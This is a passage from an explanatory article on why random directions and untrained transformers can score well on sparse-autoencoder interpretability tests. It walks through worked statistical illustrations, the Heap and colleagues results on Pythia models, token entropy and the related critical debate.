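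A small invented example shows how this inflates a correlation. Each fragment here has four tokens.

| Fragment | Actual activations | Predicted activations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly numbers | 8, 10, 8, 10 | 9, 9, 10, 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary text | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Both together | all eight | all eight | 0.96 |

The pooled score is nearly perfect even though the predictions are worthless within either fragment. When the post's author scored the top and random fragments separately, the latents beat every alternative on both.

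Random passages alone would be the fairest sample if there were enough of them. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated their scoring this way, all the scores fell substantially, but the latents still scored highest, most clearly in the early layers. They used only 640 tokens per latent, and a latent that responds to something rare might not be active anywhere in so little text. They therefore expected these scores to underestimate the latents in particular.

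Yes-or-no tests have a different problem, because a judge can score well by always answering no. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, scores each explanation on 14 passages: two with the highest activations, two from a sample weighted by activation, and ten chosen at random. If all ten random passages are inactive, a judge that calls every passage inactive is right 71% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.8 is only about 9 percentage points better.

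### Where learned latents clearly win

BERT and Pythia-70M are tiny by current standards, and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete as a judge, so the scores from 2021 and 2023 are mainly of historical interest. Shen's experiment is the closest to a modern repeat. It used an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 19 of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the latents with the layer's 4,096 units and with a dictionary of 65,536 random directions. This dictionary was entirely untrained, whereas in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines the rest of the SAE adapts to the random vectors. Only the 24 highest-scoring random directions counted as active on each token, so they had a cut-off somewhat like a latent's.

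The text came from the registered plans of clinical trials. For each of the three sets of features, Shen used a simple statistical model with a limited number of features to predict whether a trial would finish and, in a separate task, how many participants it would have. A language model then named each selected feature. A second model, given only that name, had to separate ten passages where the feature was active from ten where it wasn't. To pass, it had to classify at least 17 of the 20 correctly.

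In the standard test, the active passages were those with the highest activations. The harder test drew them evenly from weak to strong.

| Features | Trial completion, standard | Trial completion, harder | Sample size, standard | Sample size, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 46% | 25% | 38% | 16% |
| Units | 25% | 7% | 18% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

On top passages, one in five random directions received a name that another model could use to recognise its examples. Latents received such names more than twice as often. Including weakly active passages lowered every pass rate. On the completion task, it also increased the latents' lead over random directions from about two to one to about six to one. On the sample-size task, the ratio barely changed, and the difference that remained with weak passages included was only modest evidence of an advantage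 for latents (p = 0.03).

The 20% is far below the 82% for random directions in BERT, largely because the tests are very different. The annotators in the BERT study could name any property that three of ten sentences had in common. Shen's second model had to apply a name to new passages and get nearly all of them right. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, an SAE with random weights also scored only slightly above guessing. A person can often describe a random direction's top examples, but the description is usually poor at predicting what else will activate the direction.

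Shen's figures come from one SAE at one layer, on an unusually narrow kind of text. The features were also not a random sample, since for the completion task the statistical model selected 162 of about 38,000 random directions and 162 of about 1,500 latents. It selected them for how well they predicted outcomes rather than for readability, but the much larger pool of random directions gave it many more chances to find something useful.

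Shen also ran a test without written explanations. Experts had labelled 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen chose the best feature of each kind using half the trials and tested it on the other half. A feature passed if its F1 score was above 0.5. F1 combines the share of trials with the attribute that the feature detects and the share of its detections that are correct. The best latent passed for 58 attributes, the best random direction for 19 and the best unit for 5. The random directions may have beaten the units only because there were 16 times as many to choose from. The latents had no such advantage over the random directions, because the two dictionaries were the same size.

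A similar split between general and specific meanings appears when researchers describe how a direction changes a model's output. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, tested 50 random directions at each of three layers. Between 40% and 72% of them passed the study's screening, which shows that a strong enough push easily produces some visible change. Their effects on tone were mostly moods such as "melancholic" and "soft". Some SAE latents made the model take on the role of an AI assistant, but none of the random directions did.

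## Why does an arbitrary direction pick out similar examples?

A network usually gives similar inputs similar activations, and similar activations have similar scores along every direction. If one photograph of a white flower scores very high, other photographs of white flowers probably will too, even though nobody chose the direction with flowers in mind. An exemplar set contains only the highest-scoring inputs, and few kinds of input score that high, so the set often has a theme. This would explain the photographs that Szegedy and colleagues found with random directions and the sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues found using BERT.

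### Nearby inputs have nearby scores

If two inputs have activations x and y, their scores along a direction v differ by v · (x − y). When v has length 1, this difference can't be larger than the distance between x and y. Inputs with nearby activations therefore have similar scores along any direction.

Inputs that are far apart can still have the same score along a direction, because differences at right angles to the direction don't affect the score. In BERT, the ranges of the top ten scores from two text collections overlapped in 38% of comparisons, even though the sentences often had nothing in common.

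Black and colleagues argue that activations should form meaningful clusters because networks compute roughly smooth functions. The later layers process two nearby activations in much the same way, so the two inputs probably have similar meanings. A single direction can pass through several of these clusters. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the term "local concept" for a meaning that exists only as a cluster. For example, the neighbours of a sentence containing "e=mc²" may be full of numbers and symbols, even though sentences don't become steadily more mathematical along any direction.

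Clusters also appear among the top images for ordinary units. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) grouped a unit's top 100 images by the distances between their activations, then computed a vector for each group. The activations were much more similar to their group's vector than to the unit's direction. The images scored high on the unit even though their activations didn't point mainly along its direction.

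Superposition gives another reason to expect this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes interference, in which a score along one feature's direction also picks up other active features whose directions overlap with it. A random direction has no feature of its own, so its score consists entirely of interference, but it overlaps with some features more than others. In a space of 1,000 dimensions with 100,000 randomly placed features, a random direction has a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03 with a feature and about 0.14 with the closest one. The highest-scoring inputs therefore tend to be those in which the few closest features are strong.

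### An illustration with 50,000 images

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Take 50,000 images in 1,000 classes of 50, and suppose that an image's score along some direction is

score = √r × class part + √(1 − r) × individual part.

Both parts come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All 50 images in a class share one class part, but each has its own individual part. The scores of two images in the same class then have correlation r, and the scores follow a standard normal distribution whatever the value of r.

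On average, ten of the 50,000 images score above 3.54. If one image scores above 3.54, the table shows the chance that any particular other image in its class does too, and the expected number that do among all 49 others in the class.

| r | Chance for one classmate | Expected classmates above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 10 |

The 10 in the last row is based on a fixed threshold of 3.54, which more than ten images can exceed. When r is high, the number of images above this threshold varies greatly from one direction to the next, and an image above it probably belongs to a class with many other images above it. In a top ten with r = 0.8, one class typically supplies about half the images and another class about two. With r = 0.5, the leading class supplies only about two, and with r = 0 the ten images nearly always come from ten different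 classes.

Images cluster by class only at the extreme end of the ranking. With r still at 0.8, an image in a group of ten from the middle has on average 0.016 classmates among the other nine. Hundreds of classes have members with scores near the average, but very few have a class part high enough to put members in the top ten.

The calculation did not involve choosing a good direction. The class part corresponds to the score of the class's centre, and the individual part to the score of the image's displacement from that centre. Averaged over all directions, the variance between classes is proportional to the average squared distance of the class centres from the overall mean, and the total variance is proportional to the average squared distance of the images from that mean. For a random direction, r is therefore roughly the ratio of the first distance measure to the second, which a researcher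 could calculate before picking any direction. A second random direction would change the class parts and put a different class on top, giving the row a new theme about as strong as the old one.

Real clusters needn't match the labels in a dataset and may reflect colour, a pen stroke or sentence length. Related classes also lie near each other, so a row containing several breeds of dog would look coherent even though the breeds are separate classes in the model above.

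### Do real exemplar sets come from clusters?

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this on the sentences their annotators had judged. For each sentence in a top ten, they computed its dot products with its ten nearest neighbours in the collection and with the other sentences in the top ten. If the top ten came from one cluster, the two sets of dot products should have similar distributions. They measured the overlap between the two histograms on a scale from 0 to 1.

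The average overlap was 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't (p = 0.0004). It was higher where they had found a pattern in all four collections, though the difference wasn't significant in the two from Wikipedia. Both overlaps are very low, so the test is better evidence that clusters contribute to the patterns than that they explain them completely. A high overlap could also come from a concept that the direction follows everywhere, rather than from a cluster, but not if the direction's theme changes with the collection.

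Clustering doesn't guarantee a readable set. If each sentence expressed one concept and a direction combined ten concept directions equally, the top ten might contain one sentence for each concept, with no visible pattern. In the illustration, this would happen only if many classes had nearly the same high class part. When r is high, one or two classes usually dominate, because the highest few of 1,000 independent draws are usually far enough apart.

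Klindt and colleagues found a related limit in an image network. They moved in steps from the centre of one cluster of activations to the centre of another, collecting the images nearest to each point. Images collected between the centres were much less alike than those collected at the centres. This suggests that directions chosen to match clusters have an advantage over arbitrary ones, although they selected images by distance, whereas exemplar sets are usually selected by score.

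### When a few coordinates dominate

A score is a weighted sum of coordinates, so one coordinate that varies much more than the others can largely decide the ranking. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 30 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. Random directions give every coordinate the same squared weight on average, so the large one contributes 900/1,667, or 54%, of the variance. Half of all random directions give it a positive weight and favour inputs where it is high, while the rest favour inputs where it is low. Many independently drawn directions would therefore return one of the same two sets of examples.

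Some activation coordinates in language models are unusually large. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split the cosine similarity between two tokens' activations into one contribution per coordinate, and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the total. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) measured average cosine similarity in models for several kinds of data, and found values far higher than random vectors that favour no direction would plausibly produce. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found outlying coordinates in multilingual BERT, where Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) had reported none.

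High cosine similarity between activations does not by itself affect exemplar sets. If every activation contains the same large vector m, then m adds the same amount, v · m, to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers* describes outlying coordinates as causing this kind of consistent shift. A large coordinate affects the ranking only if it varies between inputs. These papers measure similarity between activations, so applying their findings to exemplar sets is an inference.

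The Quora questions in the BERT experiment show the repetition more directly. The top tens for all 768 units had 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different sentences filled them. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. The 1% of questions with the greatest average distance from the others took 48% of the places, and these outliers make the lists resemble each other. Several units had lists full of nested quotation marks, and several others had lists of film plots. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that rescaling all activations to the same length generally left the lists unchanged, so long vectors were not the main reason for the repetition. When they removed the most distant 1% or 10% of questions, the remaining top sentences still showed patterns, so a list can have a theme without outliers.

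### What the reader adds

Even unrelated examples have something in common if a reader considers enough possible themes. Suppose a reader would accept any of 100 independent themes, each of which applies to one text in 20. A given theme has a 1.2% chance of fitting at least three of ten randomly drawn texts, but the chance that at least one of the 100 themes does so is 69%. If the reader required a theme to fit at least seven of the ten, the chance of finding one would fall below 1 in 100,000.

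People's tendency to see patterns is well documented. *Position* (2024), an article criticising unscientific claims about artificial general intelligence, cites psychological research linking this tendency to superstition, conspiracy theories and the gambler's fallacy. The article explains the tendency partly through evolution, since looking for patterns can be useful overall even when some of them are false. It warns that researchers can make the same mistake when they find an unexpected pattern inside a model.

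Readers' tendency to see patterns can't fully explain the BERT results, because the annotators found patterns far more often in the top-scoring sets than in the random ones. Readers probably see some weak themes as clearer than they are, but the top-scoring sets did contain more repetition.

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the error for both as the strength of the relation the reader perceives minus the strength the evidence supports. Randomly drawn passages should support almost no relation, so they are a good check on a model that writes explanations.

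Human and machine judges may also agree because both respond to the same superficial similarities. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) had judges pick out the example that didn't belong with the others, and scores from language models and from people had a correlation of 0.84. That makes a language model a reasonable substitute for a human judge, but it is weaker evidence that the similarities are more than superficial.

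Vague themes survive because researchers usually look for examples that fit. EleutherAI, an open research group, describes a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every activating passage, so it has perfect recall. But if a dataset contained 1,000 uses of "stop" and only 50 followed one of those words, 95% of the explanation's predictions would be wrong. Looking at more top examples would never reveal this, because they would all contain "stop". Researchers need passages that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature.

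Readers can also mistake the highest- or lowest-scoring examples for a concept because they have a phrase that describes them. Offert discusses images that Gabriel Goh generated to get the highest and lowest scores from Yahoo's pornography classifier. The lowest-scoring images looked like hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. "Pastoral landscape" describes these images, but it isn't what "not pornographic" means, and Goh suspected that the theme came from the negative examples used in training.

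### Further down the ranking

If clusters and tail selection explain the coherence of random directions, the themes of those directions should fade quickly with rank. In the illustration with r = 0.8, the leading class makes up about half of the top 10 images, under a third of those ranked 11 to 50, and under a fifth of those ranked 51 to 100. A direction well aligned with the same class might rank all 50 of its members first.

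The theme would then disappear immediately, because the class has no more members. A fair test must therefore account for how common the property is. For an SAE latent, researchers can compare strongly and weakly active examples and exclude inputs where the latent is inactive.

The two score distributions should also have different shapes. Scores along a random direction sum many small, partly independent contributions, so they tend to form a bell curve. A direction aligned with a rare feature should have a long tail of high scores. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether latents with longer tails, as measured by skew and kurtosis, had better auto-interpretability scores, and found weak positive correlations. Their text gives 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis, while their table gives 0.20 and 0.15.

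They also show one latent's activity across its whole range. Its strongest activations are nearly all on apostrophes, and its weaker ones are mostly on other punctuation. The unit in the same layer that best represents apostrophes responds to different things at different strengths. This is the predicted contrast, but it is a single example, and it compares the latent with a unit rather than an arbitrary direction.

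Larger studies of units have found similar results. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided the activations of units in image classifiers into several ranges and found the best-fitting labels for each range. Of 128 randomly chosen units, only about 15% responded to related concepts in every range. The other 85% or so had several unrelated meanings, compared with 31% in earlier work that looked only at the highest activations. In some ranges, the labels were the same as those the method produces for random activations.

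Latents also become harder to interpret as their activation falls. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, an automatic score based on the similarity of passages had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 for examples from the top tenth of the activation range, and close to 0.5 for most of the rest. The researchers partly attribute this to the small model that measured similarity, which probably gave too little weight to the token where the latent was active. The prediction is therefore about how fast a theme fades, because fading alone doesn't indicate a random direction.

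The comparison by Klindt and colleagues comes close to testing this, but it uses cluster directions instead of SAE latents and units instead of random directions. The cluster directions' advantage over units lasted into the middle of the activation range. It was largest when the researchers measured similarity by colour and smaller when they measured it by category.

Two language-model experiments did include random directions. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiment, latents still scored higher than random directions when the test used randomly chosen text. Shen's experiment with clinical-trial plans matched the prediction more closely, because its harder test included weakly active passages. On the trial-completion task, random directions lost about 80% of their successes under the harder test and latents lost about 46%, as the prediction implies, but on the sample-size task both lost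 a little under 60%.

Neither experiment measured how far down the ranking a theme continues. To test this directly, a researcher could name the theme from the top ten examples, then show a judge examples from successively lower ranks, mixed with random inputs. The researcher would record the rank at which the name no longer helps the judge tell the two apart. The judge should not know which directions were random.

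## Do sparse autoencoders find plausible features in untrained transformers?

The experiments with random directions used trained networks and randomized only the direction. Heap and colleagues instead fitted ordinary SAEs to untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They had a language model explain the latents and test the explanations, which scored about as well on average as those for trained models.

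Latents in the trained and untrained models respond to different kinds of things, which the averages don't show. In the untrained models, most latents respond to one word or word fragment, or to a short list of them, whatever the surrounding text means. Deep inside the trained model, many latents respond to a variety of tokens with something in common. A latent that responds to one word is very easy to explain, so it scores at least as well as a more interesting one.

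### How the experiment worked

Heap et al. used Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three untrained versions: one with its initial weights, one with re-randomized weights, and one with the trained embeddings but random weights in the layers above them. As a control, they used the trained model with noise in place of its embeddings.

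Every SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation has coordinates, and for each token it kept the 32 largest latent activations and set the rest to zero. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text. Pythia-6.9B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so its SAEs have 262,144 latents. That is about five for every token in the model's vocabulary of roughly 50,000, more than enough for each token to have its own latent.

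The researchers then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, both to write an explanation for each latent and to take the fuzzing and detection tests. Using one model for both might raise the scores if it is good at following its own phrasing, but any increase should occur for every version of the network.

A sample of 100 latents is large enough to estimate an SAE's average fuzzing score. In the published examples from the trained Pythia-6.9B, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11. With that spread, the sample averages of two equally good SAEs would usually be within 0.03 of each other. The sample is much less useful for finding rare kinds of latent. If 1% of an SAE's latents represented something abstract, a sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time.

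### Scores by model size and layer

The trained and untrained versions of the three smallest models scored similarly on both fuzzing and detection, and scores tended to fall from the early layers to the late ones. The versions of Pythia-1B also scored similarly, but their scores did not generally fall with depth. Detection scores were similar across the versions of Pythia-6.9B too. Heap and colleagues write that the fuzzing scores for Pythia-410M "fail to distinguish between trained and randomized models".

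For Pythia-6.9B, they also published individual results for 16 latents from each version, two chosen at random from every fourth layer. The average fuzzing AUROC of these latents is 0.85 for the trained model, 0.84 for the initial weights, and 0.87 for both re-randomized versions, with or without the trained embeddings. Each average covers only 16 latents, so these small differences are not meaningful.

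Llama's explanations of the 16 latents from the noise control score 0.49 on average, which is chance level, so latents with no pattern don't score well under this method. For one of these latents, in layer 0, Llama's explanation described articles, prepositions and suffixes that were "sometimes a noun or verb". That description excludes almost nothing, and it scored 0.503. Latents from the untrained networks score above chance because they do have a pattern, though a very simple one.

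### Reconstruction and recovered loss

The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and untrained models about equally well in many settings. Explained variance, which measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations, doesn't depend on whether the network uses them, so it can be high even for an untrained model.

SAE researchers have another measure that is supposed to cover this gap. They replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the network continue from there, and check how much worse its predictions become. The result, often called recovered loss, is

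recovered loss = (L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original).

Each L is the network's average prediction error, or loss. L_original is measured with the real activations, L_SAE with the reconstruction, and L_removed with the activations replaced by zeros. A value of 1 means the network predicts as well on average with the reconstruction as with the real activations.

Recovered loss works for a trained model because removing a layer's activations raises the loss a lot. Suppose the loss is 2.5 normally, 10.5 with the activations removed and 3.0 with the reconstruction. Recovered loss is then (10.5 − 3.0)/(10.5 − 2.5), or 0.94.

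An untrained model has no useful predictions to damage, so zeroing its activations barely changes its loss. If it spreads its guesses evenly over 50,000 tokens, that loss is the natural logarithm of 50,000, about 10.8. For example, if the loss were 10.82 normally, 10.83 with the activations zeroed and 10.81 with the SAE's reconstruction, the formula would give 0.02/0.01, or 200% of the loss recovered. If the reconstruction's loss were 10.84 instead, the formula would give −100%. The SAE is equally good in both cases, but the results differ widely because the formula divides one negligible difference by another.

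Recovered loss is therefore useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same working model, but it can't show whether an SAE on an untrained model is worse than one on a trained model. The remaining metrics, explained variance and the auto-interpretability scores, don't clearly distinguish the two either.

### Do the results depend on the SAE?

Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M with 1 billion tokens, ten times the original amount, and got qualitatively similar results. In Pythia-160M, they varied the size of the dictionary from 16 to 128 times the number of coordinates and the number of active latents from 16 to 32. The measures were stable, and the versions of the network kept their relative order. These results weaken the objection that the SAEs were too poorly trained to show what makes a trained model different.

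A more extreme test on Pythia-1B used SAEs with only four active latents per token and dictionaries only twice the activation dimension, or about 4,000 latents instead of about 131,000. These SAEs were clearly worse on explained variance and recovered loss, yet their auto-interpretability scores were similar to those of the full-sized SAEs. A good auto-interpretability score therefore doesn't even show that the SAE describes the activations well.

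The auto-interpretability score is somewhat sensitive to the quality of the SAE. Severely undertrained SAEs for Pythia-1B, trained on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion, scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in the later ones. A lack of capacity, however, may not lower the score.

The researchers estimated the variation between random seeds only for Pythia-70M, using five seeds. Computing time is a likely reason. Each version of that model took about an hour on one graphics processor, whereas each version of Pythia-6.9B took about 70 hours, so five seeds for all five versions of the largest model would have taken about 73 days. The lack of repeats weakens any single comparison in the larger models. It is less serious for the overall result, because a lucky draw of random weights is unlikely to have happened at five model sizes and under three ways of producing an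 untrained network.

### Same word, different meanings

The published latents show how an untrained network can score so well. Five of them, all from Pythia-6.9B, cover the main cases.

| Network | Layer | What the top passages share | Llama's explanation | Token entropy | Fuzzing AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 28 | The character "&" | The ampersand as a conjunction | 0 | 1.000 |
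| Re-randomized | 24 | The word "vegetables" | The word "vegetables", associated with food and health | 0 | 0.960 |
| Trained | 20 | Names of film and television actors | Parts of personal names, specifically surnames | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Trained | 28 | The company Procter & Gamble | Fragments of words, often function words or affixes | 0.423 | 0.713 |
| Noise control | 28 | Nothing obvious | Various parts of speech, often function words | 0.458 | 0.506 |

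Token entropy measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. It is zero when the latent activates on only one token.

The ampersand latent has a perfect score. Its passages include a job advertisement and a reference to an economics paper, which have little in common except the ampersand. They give readers no reason to credit the network with an interesting concept, but the explanation is correct and Llama applied it successfully.

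The "vegetables" latent is easier to misread. It has an entropy of zero, so it responds only to that word and would not activate on a passage about fruit or lentils that lacked it. But its passages are about diets, home-grown produce and pickles, so a reader might well conclude that it represents healthy eating. The passages share a subject because people mostly write "vegetables" when writing about food. The network's random weights only keep that word's activations distinguishable from those of other words.

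Words with several meanings make this easy to see. In layer 12 of the model with its initial weights, a latent responds to "trainers", and its top three passages are about coaches at a tennis club, simulators for practising medical tasks, and Asics running shoes. In layer 4 of the re-randomized model, a latent responds to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". In layer 28 of the version with trained embeddings, a latent responds to "lat" in a web address for the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the surname of the Russian writer Sergei Dovlatov. If these networks had separated the different meanings, their latents would probably have done so too.

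Latents tied to one word also occur in trained networks, so they don't show that a network is untrained. In layer 0 of the trained Pythia-6.9B, one latent's top examples all contain "Security", twice in "Cyber Security" and once in the name of a professional certificate. A trained network has to represent individual words before it can do anything more complicated with them. It differs from an untrained network in what its later layers do.

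The surname latent in layer 20 is active on several names, so no single token accounts for its example set. Of its five passages, three are about Angelina Jolie, one is about Lena Dunham and one is about Olivia Colman. All three people are actors, which Llama's explanation omits. Five passages aren't enough to tell whether "surnames" or "surnames of actors" is the right description.

A latent in layer 16 of the trained model raises the same problem. The passages include street addresses in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany, and the latent seems to respond to house numbers. Llama's explanation was broader, covering numbers used as identifiers, counters and reference values, and it scored 0.957. A more precise description would gain little in a fuzzing test, since "numbers" is enough to tell a marked house number from a marked preposition.

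The Procter & Gamble latent shows the opposite error. All its passages mention the company, so its pattern is obvious to a person. Llama's explanation described the marked tokens as word fragments and did not mention the company. The score of 0.713 reflects a poor explanation more than an incoherent latent. If this happens often in the late layers of trained models, where latents are harder to describe, it will lower those models' average scores and make untrained models look better by comparison.

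### Wrong explanations with high scores

Some explanations score well although they don't match the examples. One latent in layer 0 of the trained model has five passages containing names such as Kreep, Kreikas and Kreber. Llama's explanation was words beginning with "Re", often indicating repetition, return or renewal. Those meanings are unrelated to the names, but the explanation scored 0.961, probably because the letters "re" were enough to identify the marked tokens.

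In layer 28 of the re-randomized model, all five passages for one latent contain the letters "thel", four times in a name starting with "Ethel" and once in a web address. Llama's explanation was about organisations and places where people gather, sometimes specifically for children. It scored 0.937, probably because the latent also responds to tokens that the five displayed passages don't include. Several of the explanations for untrained models list words with no apparent connection. The explanation for one latent in layer 12, which scored 0.915, lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", but the published examples contain only "literature" and the first part of "Palestine" and "Palestinian".

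A list of four unrelated words is a good guide to which tokens the latent responds to, and fuzzing tests only that. Llama's explanation also includes an attempt to unify the words, describing them as "central or fundamental aspects" together with academic works, food and atmospheric conditions. A researcher skimming thousands of these explanations could easily mistake this description for part of the finding. The score would not reveal the mistake, because it comes from the list.

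### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues used token entropy to measure this difference. If p_t is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token t, the standard formula is

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t,

where the sum runs over all tokens. A latent that responds to one token has p = 1 for that token, so H = 0. Two tokens with equal shares give 0.69, and 100 tokens with equal shares give 4.6. The noise latents respond to all kinds of words but have published values of around 0.5, so the researchers evidently rescaled the result. The values are best used for comparing latents with each other.

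Entropy rises with depth in the trained Pythia-6.9B but stays low throughout the untrained versions. The averages below are from the published examples, with eight latents in each group.

| Network | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
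| Re-randomized | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Initial weights | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Noise control | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

In the first half of the network, the trained model's latents have entropies close to those of the untrained versions. In the second half, the trained model's average entropy is more than five times as high as any untrained version's. The AUROC columns don't show this change. If anything, the trained model scores worse in the later layers, where its latents differ most from those of the untrained versions. However, eight latents per group are too few to be confident about a gap of 0.1.

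High entropy alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The noise control has the highest entropy in the early layers and matches the trained model in the later ones, because a latent that responds to noise responds to arbitrary tokens. Neither the untrained versions nor the control has latents with both high entropy and a high score, which would respond to many tokens and still fit an explanation.

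The researchers plotted entropy against fuzzing score for their full samples from Pythia-6.9B. In the untrained versions, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. In the trained model, this relationship was weaker, and some latents had both high entropy and high scores. The noise latents had high entropy and low scores, with no evident correlation between the two.

The published examples follow the same pattern. None of the 48 latents from the three untrained versions has an entropy above 0.37, and the two with the highest entropies have scores of only 0.66 and 0.62. Nine of the trained model's 16 latents have entropies above 0.4, and four of those have scores above 0.8. The four are the latents for surnames and house numbers, one for parts of file paths, and one for funerals and mourning.

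This may explain why the averages are so similar. Untrained networks have many latents that respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain. The trained network has some of these too, especially in its early layers, but its later layers also have latents that respond to many tokens. Some of those are hard to explain, and some get bad explanations. Among the published examples, the 25 untrained latents with an entropy below 0.1 have an average score of 0.90, and the other 23 untrained latents average 0.81. The nine high-entropy latents from the trained model average 0.80, about the same as those 23, even though their activation is spread far more widely.

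Token entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is. EleutherAI described a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Its entropy is zero, the same as that of a latent active on every "stop", although the network must use the preceding word to tell the cases apart. Conversely, a latent for a long list of unrelated words would have high entropy without representing any single idea. The Procter & Gamble latent's entropy of 0.423 may also come partly from the several tokens that make up the company's name.

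Comparing entropy with the auto-interpretability score helps with some of these cases, because a long list of unrelated words is hard to summarise in a short explanation. It doesn't help with the context-dependent "stop" latent, because a latent in an untrained network that is active on every "stop" could have the same entropy and fuzzing score as it.

### The critics and the change of title

The first version of the work, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025), concluded that SAE latents from trained and randomized models were "approximately equally interpretable" as measured by auto-interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues still cited the work by that title a year later.

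People soon compared the result to the dead salmon study. In a forum thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* ("ELI5" means "explain like I'm five"), an outsider to the field asked how seriously to take it, doubting that so many talented researchers could have been mistaken. Most respondents accepted the numbers but disputed their interpretation.

One commenter argued that the scores were similar because SAEs on random weights still find single-token features, which are the easiest for a language model to explain. The commenter noted that all three features sampled from the randomized models in the paper's appendix were of this kind. They also pointed out that Anthropic had already trained an SAE on a random network in 2023, but called the new paper a valid contribution because it covered many more layers and included controls. Another commenter also thought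 that the results were valid and that the scoring procedure partly explained them, citing replies from the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others.

A commenter in the thread also endorsed the view of Leo Gao, who has worked on scaling SAEs, and quoted a bet that features from random networks would be qualitatively much worse than those from real language models. The token entropy results in the later version of the paper largely support this prediction. They also support the single-token explanation, though many latents in the untrained models respond to a few unrelated tokens instead of exactly one.

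The result matters even if the scoring procedure is to blame, because researchers had used the same kind of score as evidence that SAEs find meaningful features in trained models. If latents that merely identify words score high, a high average in a trained model is weaker evidence than it seemed, even if that model's latents are better. The critics have good reason to think that SAEs for trained and untrained models differ, but the evidence comes from individual latents and their entropies, which the average score leaves out.

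Another commenter was also unsurprised, but because they expected SAEs to learn features of the data rather than the model. Heap and colleagues had suggested something similar in the first version of their paper, where they used toy data to explore whether random layers preserve, or even amplify, sparsity already present in text. If so, a latent can accurately describe the activations without corresponding to any computation learned in training.

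The version accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes a narrower claim. Its title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, is about the metrics rather than what SAEs can do. The abstract limits the similarity to "many settings" and concludes that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found learned features that matter to the network's computation. The first version had already suggested that existing tests may not capture how abstract a latent is. This point became central to the argument in the later version, and according to its appendix, only the trained transformers produce more complex semantic features.

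Heap and colleagues call the usual metrics "useful but insufficient" and recommend that researchers routinely run the same analysis on randomized networks and develop measures that specifically target abstractness. They do not claim that SAEs fail on trained models, and their experiment could not show that. They tested one type of SAE on one family of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. A larger trained model might have a greater share of abstract latents, which would make the difference in entropy easier to find. The average fuzzing score would not necessarily rise, since those latents may also be harder to explain.

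## Do other comparisons of trained and untrained networks agree?

Only some comparisons agree. Heap and colleagues' average scores barely differed between trained and untrained language models, but tests on board games and videos have found large differences. Vision researchers disagree about whether untrained networks contain units that prefer faces. Much of the conflict arises because the tests define success differently. Untrained networks do well on tests that accept any consistent trigger, but badly on tests for a concept that researchers named beforehand and that a network would have to compute from its input.

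### A one-layer transformer with shuffled weights

The 2023 experiment that a forum commenter compared with Heap and colleagues' work used a one-layer transformer. The researchers made a random version by shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement. They then trained SAEs on the layer's 512 hidden units in both versions.

Many latents from the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers found no interpretations of these that made much sense.

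In the experiment's appendix, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's when a language model explained the latents and predicted their activations. Heap and colleagues, however, cite this experiment as one in which auto-interpretability scores distinguished the two models.

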